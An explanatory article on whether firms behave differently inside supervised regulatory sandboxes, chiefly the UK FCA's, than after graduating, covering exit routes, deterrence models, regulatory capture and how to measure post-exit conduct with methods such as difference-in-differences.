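# Do firms behave differently inside supervised regulatory trials than after them?

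## What is a supervised regulatory trial, and what changes when it ends?

A supervised regulatory trial is a limited period in which a regulator lets a firm operate under special terms and watches it more closely than usual. The firm can try a new product on real people before it meets every ordinary requirement. Regulators of finance, health care and transport run such trials. Many do so through a regulatory sandbox, a standing programme that usually has a selected group of firms, a customer limit and an end date.

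The best-known sandbox belongs to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom. The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016. More than 95 other regulators have since copied the model, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its services for innovative firms.

When a trial ends, someone has to decide whether the firm may carry on and on what terms, which partly means predicting how the firm will behave. According to *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025), a policy paper from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, the FCA can authorise a firm only if it is satisfied that the firm meets the minimum standards now and will keep meeting them. A regulator that treats good trial results as evidence of future compliance is assuming that the firm will behave after the trial as it did while the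 regulator was watching.

### From application to final report

Getting into the FCA's sandbox is hard. The *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a proposal that falls within the regulator's remit, is new, benefits consumers and is ready to test, from a firm that needs the help. The last requirement disadvantages firms the regulator already knows well, because having a dedicated supervisor or a lot of compliance staff counts against an applicant. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff sift applications in two to three weeks, and a panel of senior decision makers then takes another eight to twelve.

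The FCA accepted 172 (27%) of the 629 firms that had applied by the end of 2023. In 2025 the acceptance rate was 13%, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Most of that year's applicants to the trials and a sister advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 31% of the applications involved AI. Firms in the trials are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the industry, mostly very small and chosen for their promise.

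An accepted firm gets a case officer, an FCA employee who is its main contact, and the two spend about four weeks preparing the test. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* call for a written plan with a timeline, measures of success, a limit on customers or transactions, customer safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. The limit is strict, but the test should still include enough customers to produce statistically relevant data. The standards give no figure for the limit or the minimum, so the firm and its case officer have to agree on both. Tests normally last about six months.

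Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* draws on 2018 interviews with several firms that had been through the sandbox or were still in it. Firms were largely free to choose their own performance indicators, which normally tracked business goals, such as customer take-up, rather than compliance with rules. A trial can therefore count as successful because customers liked the product. The case officer may well have learned a good deal about how the firm treated those customers, but the headline result need not include this.

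During the test, the regulator may temporarily suspend a rule, or its enforcement, for the firm. But this relief is limited: the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page warns applicants that the programme "is not regulatory exempt", and a firm still needs permission to carry out a regulated activity. Most start-ups get a restricted authorisation, which is a real licence with requirements scaled down to the test and no permission to do anything beyond it. The FCA used this tool more than any other in the sandbox's first year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

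Two other tools, waivers and no-action letters, fit the definition of temporary relief more closely. A waiver sets aside or modifies one of the FCA's own rules for the test. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA report that proposed the programme, describes this as permission for "what would otherwise be a temporary breach of our rules". The FCA cannot waive national or international law. A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to act against a described practice while stated conditions are met. The FCA's version lasts only as long as the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action, so the firm remains liable to its customers. Those customers generally keep their usual rights to complain to an ombudsman and to claim compensation if the firm fails, though the FCA cautioned in 2015 that a waiver could narrow the compensation cover.

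In its guide for applicants, the FCA promises close monitoring by the sandbox team, though how close depends on the test. In 2015 it suggested that for a firm testing blockchain transactions, someone might check daily that payments went through correctly and on time. It also thought it should keep the right to close a trial early.

Once testing stops, the firm has three months to submit a final report on the test's aim and results. If it held a restricted authorisation and wants to continue, it applies for a "variation of permission" to lift the restrictions.

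### The ways out

Exit is the end of a firm's trial terms, by whatever route. In Britain the usual route is graduation to an ordinary licence or full authorisation. The restrictions end, along with any waiver or letter that came with the test, and the full set of rules applies to the firm. Its case officer hands it over to the ordinary supervisors. Instead of a report on the trial, it must now submit the same returns and notifications as any other authorised firm.

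Finishing a trial does not guarantee this outcome. *Exit from a Sandbox and Next Steps* (Didenko, 2019) compares the rules of several countries' sandboxes. Malaysia's central bank, for instance, can forbid a wider launch if the test fails on its agreed measures or the product has unintended consequences for the public or financial stability.

A regulator can also keep the special terms in force after the trial. This creates a standing exemption, which is lasting permission for one firm or a whole class of firms to operate outside a rule. According to Didenko, Dutch supervisors review each arrangement and may adapt it, discontinue it or leave it in force indefinitely, along with its constraints and requirements. If they leave it in force, the firm stays outside the rule, and those requirements determine whether anyone still watches it closely or receives reports from it.

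The same Dutch review can end in a change to the general law if the supervisor decides that the rule itself was the problem. The new rule then applies to every firm in the market, including those that were never in a trial. None of them has a case officer, and they report what the amended rule requires. This route relies most on trial results, because it applies them to firms that were not tested.

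Some regulators, including Canadian securities regulators, have kept granting waivers firm by firm instead of licensing firms in the ordinary way or changing the rule for everyone. The regulator must review the firm again whenever a waiver comes up for renewal, and each waiver's conditions set the firm's reporting duties. Arizona has a similar stopgap. A firm can ask for up to one more year of testing while it seeks a licence, and must write to the state's attorney general every three months. As Didenko quotes the statute, these letters must cover the firm's progress towards the licence but need not cover how it treats customers.

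The remaining routes end the trial without giving the firm wider permission. A firm may withdraw, sometimes after a notice period and usually with a duty to honour what it already owes customers. In the first year of the FCA's trials, one firm started its exit plan because too few people wanted its product. Supervision ends once such a firm has wound down and filed any final report.

Withdrawal can also be partial. One firm that Deloitte interviewed became a technology supplier and cut back the regulated activity it had originally planned. It stayed in business with fewer financial rules to follow, and the regulator had less of its activity to supervise.

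The regulator decides whether to close a trial. Singapore's financial regulator can end one if the risks from a flaw outweigh the benefits and the firm accepts that it cannot fix the flaw in time. If Malaysia's central bank revokes a firm's approval, the firm must stop serving new and existing customers, tell them about their rights to redress, dispose of their confidential data and compensate those who lost money in the test. It must also report on these steps within 30 days, so attention and reporting both increase for that month and then stop.

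### Two meanings of "exemption"

People use "exemption" both for the relief a firm has during a trial and for the permission it may get afterwards. In its 2015 report, the FCA considered an exemption of the first kind, a legal amendment that would have freed sandbox firms from the need for authorisation as long as they complied with the sandbox's conditions. It dropped the idea as unfeasible because European law required many of those firms to be authorised anyway. The exemption would have come with a customer limit and a sandbox team.

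The Dutch arrangements that stay in force indefinitely are also exemptions, and their wording may hardly change when the trial ends. But the relief no longer has an end date, and perhaps nobody is assigned to monitor the firm. Because "exemption" alone could refer to either arrangement, from here on "temporary relief" means what a firm has during the trial and "standing exemption" means what it keeps afterwards.

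### Conduct, risk controls and disclosure

Asking whether a firm "behaves the same" after leaving the trial combines several aspects of its behavior that can change independently. Automated financial advice, which a number of firms tested in the sandbox's first year, is an example.

Conduct is how a firm treats customers, patients or road users in practice. For an advice firm, it includes whether the advice suits the person who receives it.

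Risk controls are the checks, staff, limits and technical safeguards a firm uses to prevent or catch harm. In one test the FCA describes, customers received advice automatically, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that it was suitable.

Disclosure is what a firm tells regulators and the public about its performance, incidents and changes. The rules of Malaysia's central bank, as quoted by Didenko, require a final report with a full account of all incident reports and of how the firm resolved customer complaints.

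Suppose the advice firm removes a risk control by dropping the human check a year after graduating. If the algorithm has become good enough, customers may still be getting equally suitable advice, in which case the firm's conduct has not changed. Or the advice may have got worse without anyone outside the firm knowing, because nothing as detailed replaced the final report.

The public often learns little about a trial even while it is running. The FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential, Arizona exempts its sandbox files from public records law, and the Dutch supervisors publish only anonymised accounts. An outsider who wants to compare a firm's conduct before and after exit may therefore have no information about its conduct during the trial.

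### More rules, less attention

When a firm graduates from a supervised trial, it has to meet more legal requirements than it did during the trial, and in most cases fewer people at the regulator are familiar with it.

The FCA oversees too many firms to supervise each one closely. In *Modernising our supervisory model* (2025), a letter to chief executives, it wrote that it had historically kept up close, continuous supervision of about 60 to 70 of the largest firms. It monitored roughly 38,000 others by theme and responded when harm occurred. Fewer than one firm in 500 was therefore supervised continuously, and a ten-person start-up that has just left the sandbox is very unlikely to be among them. This arrangement was already in place the year before the sandbox opened, when Regulation Tomorrow's legal blog post *FCA's new approach to supervising firms* (2015) noted that firms outside the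 top group had no named supervisor and were to take their questions to the FCA's contact centre.

These firms must still meet the minimum standards, and the regulator can still investigate, restrict or punish them. But the FCA's *Our approach to supervision* (2024) explains that the regulator supervises most of them as a "portfolio", grouping firms that share a business model and looking for risks across the group. After the trial, such a firm deals with an analyst who knows its type of business instead of a person who knew its product.

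Supervision is a matter of degree, and the boundary between "supervised" and "unsupervised" is changing. Through 2026 the FCA has been moving to a model in which more firms have a dedicated contact, and firms with a dedicated team get a work programme scaled to their risk instead of continuous scrutiny. A separate function, Early and High Growth Oversight, looks for fast-growing firms, some of them newly authorised, and engages with them before problems arise.

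The date of exit can also be unclear. One blockchain start-up told Deloitte that it had handed in its final report but was still talking to its sandbox case officer and had not yet moved to the normal supervisory team. Anyone comparing the firm during and after the trial would have to decide whether this period counts as part of the trial.

The Treasury's 2025 paper proposes an intermediate stage, which needs an Act of Parliament. New firms could hold a provisional licence for up to 18 months, under closer monitoring than a similar firm with full authorisation, and would then have to qualify fully or wind down. The Treasury considers products unlikely to be suitable if their harms may surface only after the licence expires, and gives pension advice as a possible example. Delayed harm can distort the results of other trials too. A firm that never changes its conduct can look better in a six-month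 test than it will in ten years, because the bad outcomes have not happened yet.

The FCA's *High-growth firms* (2026) also provides some direct evidence that controls can fall behind once a firm is licensed and growing. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the FCA examined 15 fast-growing licensed firms in asset management, wealth management and payments. In some, governance had not kept pace with the business. Some had taken on different kinds of customer without updating their policies to match. Others did well, and some put off expanding until their existing controls were stronger. The review cannot show how common the problem is after a trial, because it gives no counts, covers only firms chosen for their fast growth, and was not designed to study sandbox graduates.

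## Why might a firm's conduct change after the trial?

Fewer people watch a firm after it leaves the trial, which is the usual reason given for expecting its behaviour to worsen. Economists who study enforcement assume that a firm pays for a compliance control as long as the control costs less than the loss the firm expects without it.

### A small model of deterrence

Let c be the yearly cost of a control and p the chance that the regulator detects the firm dropping it. Let L be what the firm then loses, including fines, compensation, customers and, during a trial, the licence it hopes to get. A firm that cares only about money keeps the control if

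c < p × L

Suppose an advice firm spends £100,000 a year on qualified people who check its automated recommendations, and would lose £1 million if the regulator found that the checks had stopped. Stopping them saves money only if the chance of detection is below 10%, which is the cost of the checks divided by the loss. During the trial a case officer follows the test closely, so assume the chance is 50%. The expected loss from stopping is then £500,000, and the firm keeps the checks. After the trial the firm is one of tens of thousands the regulator supervises, so assume the chance falls to 5%. The expected loss is then £50,000, and the firm stops the checks even though nobody there has become less honest.

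These numbers are invented, but the model helps identify which controls are at risk. A control that costs £20,000 a year is worth keeping even at p = 0.05. A firm would cut expensive controls that outsiders cannot easily see, such as human review, before it cut a risk warning on its website.

In the model, disclosure affects p. Without a case officer, the regulator depends more on what the firm reports, so a firm that has dropped a control has a reason to report less about it. Lying is riskier than omission because a discovered lie would add to L. The model therefore predicts that firms will leave information out more often than they will falsify it.

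A 1988 model by the economist Joseph Harrington is closer to the situation of a firm on trial. In the model, a regulator inspects one group of firms often and fines violators heavily, and inspects a second group rarely and fines violators lightly. A firm caught violating in the second group moves to the first, and a firm found complying in the first has a chance of moving to the second. If compliance costs are in a middle range, a firm profits most by complying in the first group until it is moved to the second, and then violating the rules.

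Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested how inspection rules affect compliance among 114 undergraduates. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round. A closely inspected player who violated had a 50% chance of a 300-dollar fine, an expected loss of 150 dollars, so violating was cheaper in that round alone. But a player whom inspectors found complying had a 90% chance of moving to a group with a 20% chance of inspection and a 50-dollar fine.

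Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, so a transfer out of close inspection was valuable. A player who starts under close inspection, complies until transferred and then violates has an expected cost of about $880 over the whole game, compared with $1,500 for violating throughout. If the chance of transfer is 10% instead of 90%, the first strategy costs about $1,740, so violating throughout is less expensive.

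In the version with the 90% chance, players complied 63% of the time under close inspection and 11% under light inspection. For a firm on trial, graduation corresponds to the transfer. The prospect of graduating can make the firm behave better than fines alone would, but that incentive disappears once the firm has its licence. If this is right, good conduct during a trial partly reflects the firm's desire to leave it.

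Students playing for about $13 are very different from a company's board, though, and even they did not follow the theory closely. Under the theory, everyone would comply when inspected closely and nobody would comply when inspected lightly. But more than a third of the choices made under close inspection were violations. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by supposing that people tend to choose the more profitable option but don't always do so.

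Deterrence models also struggle to explain why firms comply when they have little to fear. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note in a study of paper mills that regulators have few inspectors and limited penalties, yet most firms still seem to comply. Researchers outside economics credit social norms and corporate culture, while economists have turned to repeated-game models like Harrington's. A firm that complies out of conviction would keep complying after the trial, but one that complied to earn lighter treatment would no longer have a reason to.

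### How the sign can reverse

The worked example changed p and held everything else still. In practice L and c change at exit too, often in the control's favour.

A full licence is worth more than a place in a trial. At p = 0.05, a firm will keep the £100,000 control if it has more than £2 million to lose, and a growing financial company could easily have that much at stake. *Regulation with Experimentation*, a theoretical paper on activities with uncertain payoffs, includes this continuing threat. In its model, testing comes before adoption, learning continues afterwards, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal.

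But L may rise by less than this suggests, because the licence a firm hoped to get was already part of L during the trial. Most firms had good reason to expect one, since about 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first group were heading for a wider launch, according to the FCA. Most of the increase in L would have to come from the business a firm builds after the trial.

A firm can also be caught and keep its licence. The FCA fined the bank Monzo £21,091,300 for inadequate controls against financial crime between October 2018 and August 2020. Monzo is not a sandbox case, but its fine is an example of what L can be for a licensed firm. The bank had 12 million customers by April 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025), so the fine came to less than £2 per customer. Monzo had also repeatedly breached a requirement not to open accounts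 for high-risk customers, so even a targeted restriction did not secure compliance.

Costs change as well. A monitoring system that costs £100,000 a year regardless of the number of users costs £100 per customer for 1,000 trial customers and £2 per customer for 50,000. The larger firm has more reason to keep the system because it usually has much more to lose, while switching it off would still save the same £100,000. If each customer instead needs a human check, the cost of the control (c) grows along with the potential loss (L), and the firm may be no more inclined to keep the control than before.

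By the time a firm leaves the trial, it has also already paid part of the cost of the control. Suppose that £60,000 of the £100,000 went on designing the control and training staff, and that running it costs £40,000 a year. After exit, the firm weighs only the £40,000 against the £50,000 expected loss, so it keeps the control even at p = 0.05. One firm told the FCA that continuous dialogue during its test had led it to develop more rigorous policies and processes than it otherwise would have. Keeping such policies may be easier than replacing them.

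When the full rules return, a firm has a new reason to stop anything that only a waiver had permitted, but the special safeguards of the trial may lapse. For example, the FCA made a firm that guaranteed house sales within 90 days hold more capital than the regulations required, and in many tests of money transfers by digital currency it made firms promise full refunds if funds went missing. The regulator says it also works to keep safeguards in place after testing. But unless it writes them into the licence, a firm that has left the trial can meet every ordinary rule and still protect its customers less than it did during testing.

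Finally, p may not fall as far as it does in the example. The enhanced supervision described on the FCA's *Early and High Growth Oversight* page covers up to 300 firms, and a sandbox graduate is more likely than most firms to be among them. The FCA chooses which firms to contact, so firms cannot apply.

### What the model leaves out

A start-up can break a rule because nobody there understands how it applies, a possibility the model leaves out by treating every lapse as a decision. During the trial, the start-up can ask case officers, who explain how the rules fit an unusual product and bring in specialists from elsewhere in the regulator. In *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (Fahy, 2021), some British financial technology firms described the sandbox as a way to get feedback from the regulator that they could not get elsewhere. For a small company, this help amounts to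 free legal advice, and it ends when the company leaves the trial.

Nikhil Rathi, then head of the FCA, acknowledged the gap when he announced a "regulatory nursery" for new licensees. He said that newly authorised firms were treated "in the same way as a firm with a long track record", according to Finextra's *FCA to introduce regulatory nursery for newly licenced firms*. The nursery and the enhanced supervision that the FCA now offers address this problem for the firms they reach. Other firms can hire lawyers and compliance staff if they have the money.

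The FCA reported that at least 40% of the firms that completed testing in the first group received investment during or after their tests. Investors usually want growth, and a manager who has promised it may be reluctant to slow down sign-ups and may put off hiring a compliance officer. Monzo's customer base grew from about 600,000 in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022, and the FCA found that its financial crime controls had not kept pace.

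Investment can improve controls too. *The Sandbox Paradox* (Knight and Mitchell, 2020) reports that Australia's securities regulator considers a shortage of capital a danger to consumers, because it pushes firms to launch before they have checked that they are ready or hired competent people. Some of the firms that Fahy interviewed also said that investors or business partners had pressed them to enter the sandbox, and some of these backers wanted the regulatory problems resolved before they put money in. Investors' effect on controls probably depends on whether they expect to bear the cost of a failure.

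Even a firm that wants to keep its controls may be unable to apply them to many more customers. In most of the early tests of automated advice, the FCA had qualified advisers check the algorithm's output. Suppose an adviser can check 20 recommendations a day. A six-month test with 500 customers produces about four a day, which one adviser can handle. With 50,000 customers, there are about 400 a day, and the firm needs 20 advisers. If it has three, it will check a sample or check faster, though its written policy may stay the same.

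A firm can replace a manual check used in the trial with something better. In one test, an experienced adviser corrected an algorithm's recommendations before customers received them, and the firm could then use the corrections to amend the algorithm. Dropping the adviser later might be a sensible result of the trial, provided someone had measured how often the amended algorithm was wrong. FCA staff who reviewed fast-growing firms found that some had strengthened their transaction monitoring with a mix of partner tools, manual review and real-time controls.

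The product may also change. Around a third of the firms that tested in the first group used what they had learned to "significantly pivot" their business model before the wider launch. The FCA reasonably lists this as an indicator of success, since one purpose of a test is to find faults. But the regulator then has trial results for a business model the firm no longer uses, and controls designed for the old version may miss the risks of the new one. Some firms in the FCA's later review were making more use of AI or outside suppliers without properly considering whether they still had enough resources to manage their risks.

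### A regulator with a stake in the result

Some critics doubt that the trial record is accurate, because the regulator that writes or accepts it has reasons to want the trial to go well.

The general worry is regulatory capture, where a regulator puts an industry's interests ahead of the public's, with or without corruption. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, is mostly concerned with "cognitive capture", in which officials who get their information from firms come to see the market as the firms do, especially when the technology is hard to understand. Allen argues that sandboxes make this more likely because the regulator has picked a firm, helped it and become partly responsible for its success. Officials then become "cheerleaders", in Allen's account, and may be reluctant to share what they learn with other regulators. Knight and Mitchell add that sandboxes often have a stated aim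 of supporting the industry, and that they give chosen firms an advantage over competitors, which invites favouritism. They also accept that a well-run sandbox could benefit consumers, and that in 2020 there was little data on whether the dangers were real.

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the FCA's sandbox of "riskwashing". The term is modelled on greenwashing, and they use it when a financial regulator makes a company's products or processes seem less risky through a superficial or narrow imitation of real risk assessment. A riskwashed product can still be safe, but they object that the approval does not show whether it is.

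One possible explanation is the design of the sandbox. A test on a small, carefully selected group of customers cannot show what a product would do to the financial system at full scale. The dialogue between firm and regulator is closed to outsiders, which makes it easy to be selective about what customers and competitors hear. Officials who helped shape a firm's risks during the test are also not independent when they judge those risks.

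The last point seems the most relevant to conduct after exit, and the FCA's review of its first year gives it some support. The review used three indicators of success for consumer protection: every test had followed the standard safeguards, staff had worked with firms on extra ones, and one firm had used its exit plan successfully. None measures complaints, losses or unsuitable sales. Still, the argument rests on the sandbox's design. Brown and Piroska worked from public documents and secondary sources because the sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions, and they do not identify a firm whose risks the FCA understated.

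The best evidence on the other side comes from Fahy's interviews with 21 senior managers. Thirteen gave speed and convenience as a reason for wanting to enter the sandbox, 13 gave legal compliance and 10 gave reputation. None said outright that they wanted to bend policy in their favour, though 6 of 36 questionnaire respondents mentioned influence. Fahy argues that firms want the approval of a regulator that others respect, and that this approval is worth less if the regulator looks biased. Firms and regulators therefore both have an interest in a credible process.

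This is a fair answer to the claim that firms join to capture the regulator, although the sample is small and few managers would admit to covert lobbying. It does not answer Allen's argument, because cognitive capture can happen without the firm intending it. Some of the interviews also support the riskwashing charge. Managers readily said that everyone knows a sandbox place is not an endorsement, but several wanted a place because partners and investors would treat it as a mark of credibility.

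Capture could affect what happens after exit in two ways. First, a regulator that has publicly celebrated a firm may be slower to act against it, which lowers p, L or both. Second, the firm may notice this reluctance. Managers who had been through the sandbox tended to tell Fahy that they now saw the FCA as more flexible than before. Flexibility may only mean that the FCA listens to unusual proposals, but a firm that took it to mean leniency would expect a smaller penalty.

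The other effect is on how conduct is recorded. Suppose a firm gives unsuitable advice to 5% of its customers both during and after the trial. If a lenient trial report gives the figure as 2% and a stricter supervisor later finds 5%, the firm will appear to have got much worse when it has not changed. If nobody looks that closely after the trial, the report's error may never be discovered.

Longer supervision would not necessarily fix this. Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro on the Canadian regulators that kept cryptocurrency trading platforms on sandbox-style terms after the platforms left the sandbox. Sarro found that these regulators tended to act only when a risk resembled a familiar one from traditional securities, or when consumers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

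One remedy is to limit what a good trial report can do for a firm. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company leaves an AI sandbox with an exit report that authorities must take "positively into account". *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the report does not create a legal presumption that the product conforms to the Act. The paper cites Brown and Piroska on the safety concerns such a presumption could raise. It also gives the argument in favour, that firms would avoid repeating work and reach the market sooner.

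### What each explanation predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same firm, and some produce the same overall result. Timing helps to separate them. If deterrence is the main influence, a firm should drop costly controls soon after leaving the trial, even if it has barely grown. If growth is outrunning the controls, problems should increase with customer numbers. Some mistakes that follow the loss of a case officer should cost the firm money, since they are unintended. Results can also worsen without any change in the firm's behaviour, because it now serves different people.

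| Explanation | Conduct | Risk controls | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker deterrence | Worse where treating customers well is expensive | Costly, hard-to-see controls go early; cheap ones stay | Thinner, especially about the controls that went |
| More to lose | Same or better | Kept or strengthened as the business grows | Fuller where concealment would cost more than candour |
| Full rules replace trial terms | Closer to the ordinary legal standard | Standard controls arrive; special safeguards may lapse | Routine returns replace the detailed trial report |
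| Habits and systems persist | Little change | Kept, though they may slowly go out of date | Internal records continue, whether or not anyone asks for them |
| Loss of the case officer | More mistakes, including unprofitable ones | Gaps that the firm does not know about | Late or incomplete through error |
| Growth outruns controls | Gradually worse | Unchanged on paper; backlogs and partial checks in practice | Out of date, so problems surface late |
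| Product changes | Better or worse, starting at an identifiable change | Designed for the earlier version | Trial results describe a product no longer on sale |
| Regulator invested in success | No real change at exit; the trial record was too favourable | Weaknesses date from the trial | Problems missing from trial reports emerge later, often through outsiders |

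## How can a change in conduct be told from other changes?

If a firm's complaint rate doubles after it leaves a trial, the firm may be treating customers worse, or something else may have changed. A before-and-after comparison mixes changed conduct with five other things: selection effects, scale effects, new rules, a new version of the product, and changed detection, which means that someone now looks for harm more or less carefully. Any of the five can change the figures when conduct has stayed the same, or hide a real change in conduct.

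### What else changes at exit

A selection effect is a difference that arises because the firms in a trial were unlike other firms from the start. It matters most when a regulator uses trial results to set rules for a whole market. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found some evidence that the British sandbox selects better companies. If it does, an average firm would do worse than the trial firms on the same terms, even if no trial firm changed its conduct.

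Luck can also make firms seem to behave worse after a trial. Imagine ten firms that each give unsuitable advice to 5% of customers, and that each serve 100 customers during the trial. By chance, some will record two or three bad cases and others seven or eight. If the regulator graduates the five firms with the best results, their average during the trial will probably be between 3% and 4%. Afterwards it will return to about 5%, and the firms will seem to be behaving worse.

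A scale effect is a difference caused by a firm serving more, or different, people after the trial. Suppose an investment app harms 1% of experienced investors and 4% of beginners. If the trial includes only experienced investors and the app then opens to equal numbers of both, its overall harm rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, even though it treats each group the same as before.

The best measurement of selection and scale effects comes from *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), which analysed 111 randomised trials of Opower programmes that encourage households to use less energy. The trials covered 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. The selection effect arose because utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more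 strongly. The scale effect arose because utilities began with heavy users of energy, so savings fell as the programme spread to everyone else.

Changes caused by new rules are harder to classify. If a firm drops a practice because its temporary relief has ended, its conduct has changed, but the change doesn't show how the firm behaves when fewer people are watching. A new version of the product is a different problem because it can be more or less harmful than the old one even if the firm is just as careful.

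### Fewer complaints, more harm

A change in detection is probably the easiest to overlook, because it can make a worsening firm look better. For example, an advice firm might serve 1,000 customers during its trial and another 1,000 in the same length of time afterwards. During the trial, staff phone every customer and record a complaint whenever the advice was unsuitable, which gives 20 complaints. After the trial, 40 customers receive unsuitable advice, but staff phone only 200 of the 1,000, picked at random. Those 200 will include about eight of the 40. If nobody complains without being asked, recorded complaints fall from 20 to about eight, even though twice as many customers received unsuitable advice.

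Dividing by the number of customers phoned corrects for this. The rate is 20 in 1,000 (2%) during the trial and 8 in 200 (4%) afterwards. The correction works only because the firm picked the 200 at random. If it had phoned its happiest customers, or waited for people to complain, nobody could work out the true rate from its records.

How closely people look for a problem can greatly affect how often they record it. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, reviewed studies of patients with severe head injuries. Among those given drugs to prevent blood clots, the share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively the hospitals looked. Some hospitals tested only patients with symptoms, while staff in one study scanned patients twice a week. The patients may have differed too, but a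 nearly fourfold gap is large enough to hide most of the changes a regulator would want to find after a trial.

A new reporting form can also change a firm's figures when its conduct has not changed. Until 2016, British financial firms did not have to report complaints that they resolved by the end of the next business day. Once they had to, the half-yearly total rose from 2.06 million to 3.32 million, and the FCA's *Complaints Data Analysis* (2017) attributes much of the increase to the new form. Some of the increase was real, since complaints about payment protection insurance, which firms rarely resolve that fast, rose from about 935,000 to 1.11 million. Complaints about advice and selling fell from 59% of the total to 43%, although their number rose from roughly 1.2 million to 1.4 million. When a firm leaves a sandbox and replaces its detailed trial report with ordinary returns, its figures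 may jump for the same reason.

The same data show why a fair comparison needs two simpler corrections: following the same firms and using rates instead of totals. Motor insurance complaints seemed to rise by 9% in six months, but among firms that had reported in both periods the rise was 0.21%. Nearly all of the 9% rise came from firms reporting for the first time. Packaged accounts, which come with extras such as insurance, drew fewer than half as many complaints as current accounts, but four times as many per 1,000 accounts.

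### A study that could tell them apart

A good study would collect the same measure before and after a firm leaves the trial. For the advice firm, researchers could check a random sample of recommendations every month, using the same definition of "unsuitable" throughout, which rules out changes in detection. If they also record the type of customer and the version of the product, they can compare beginners before exit with beginners after it, and do the same for customers using the old version. These comparisons account for product changes and much of the scale effect.

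The study would also need firms that leave at different dates. If they all left in the same month, the effect of a recession or a new law in that month would look like an effect of leaving. With staggered dates, researchers can compare a firm that has just left with similar firms still in the trial, because a recession would affect both. Both groups also went through the same admission process, so selection is less of a worry.

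Eventually, however, every firm leaves the trial, and none remain inside to compare with. That is one reason to include firms that never took part but are similar in size, age, product and growth. They show how such firms change anyway as they take on customers, which helps to rule out the ordinary effects of growth and industry-wide trends.

Economists can estimate the effect of leaving a trial with a "difference-in-differences" calculation. Suppose justified complaints rise from 4 to 7 per 1,000 customers at firms that left a trial, and from 5 to 6 at matched firms over the same months. The estimated effect of leaving is (7 − 4) − (6 − 5), or 2 per 1,000. The two groups' rates may start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount if the first group had stayed in the trial.

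It also assumes that firms did not change their conduct in anticipation of leaving the trial. That is doubtful here, because a firm usually knows its exit date and has most reason to behave well just before the regulator decides on its licence. Comparing that period with the following year would exaggerate the decline in conduct. Exit dates can also be vague. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) warns that anticipation and wrongly recorded treatment are particularly troublesome when groups switch at different times. Leaving out the months on either side of exit would help, but it would also leave less data.

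Most of these methods were built for treatments that start and then continue, but a trial ends. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, explain that some methods for treatments that switch off assume no "carryover", meaning that past treatment does not affect later outcomes. This assumption fails if a firm keeps the checks it built during the trial. Comparing such a firm with one that never took part measures the lasting effect of the whole trial. Researchers can get closer to the effect of leaving by comparing it with a firm still in the trial.

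The choice of statistical method also matters, though perhaps less than economists have feared, and for supervised trials getting the data is a much bigger obstacle. The older standard regression can compare firms leaving a trial now with firms that left long ago. If the early leavers are still getting worse, the later ones look better than they should, and the estimate can have the wrong sign. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, reran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to newer methods reversed the sign in 12% to 15% of comparisons, but in only 3% to 4% did the sign reverse and the two estimates differ by a statistically significant amount.

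Finally, someone other than the firm should record the outcomes, so that a change in the firm's candour isn't mistaken for a change in its conduct. Australia already has part of what this requires. According to guidance from its securities regulator, ASIC's *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*, firms in the sandbox must belong to an independent complaints scheme during the test and for at least 12 months afterwards. ASIC also publishes a register of businesses that have used the sandbox, so researchers could find them.

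Complaints reach the scheme only from customers who notice harm and report it. Drug regulators tell companies not to use similar data, the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in, to estimate how common a side effect is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. Random audits by an outsider would provide better data.

Even in this study, it would be hard to separate the effect of losing the regulator's attention from the effect of the full rules returning, because both usually happen on the same day. Comparing firms that leave trials in different ways might separate the two. A Dutch firm whose special arrangement stays in force keeps its rules while supervision may lessen, whereas a British firm that completes a trial faces a change in both. Exit dates are also not random, since firms tend to leave when they are ready. A regulator could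 remove that problem by choosing exit dates at random within a range of a few months.

### Why most trials are too small

Serious harm is usually rare, so a trial without any may just have had too few customers. Let p be the chance of harm in each case. If cases are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

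(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a firm serves 300 customers without harming any, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is about 1 in 100. A firm with that rate would have about a 5% chance of harming none of 300 customers.

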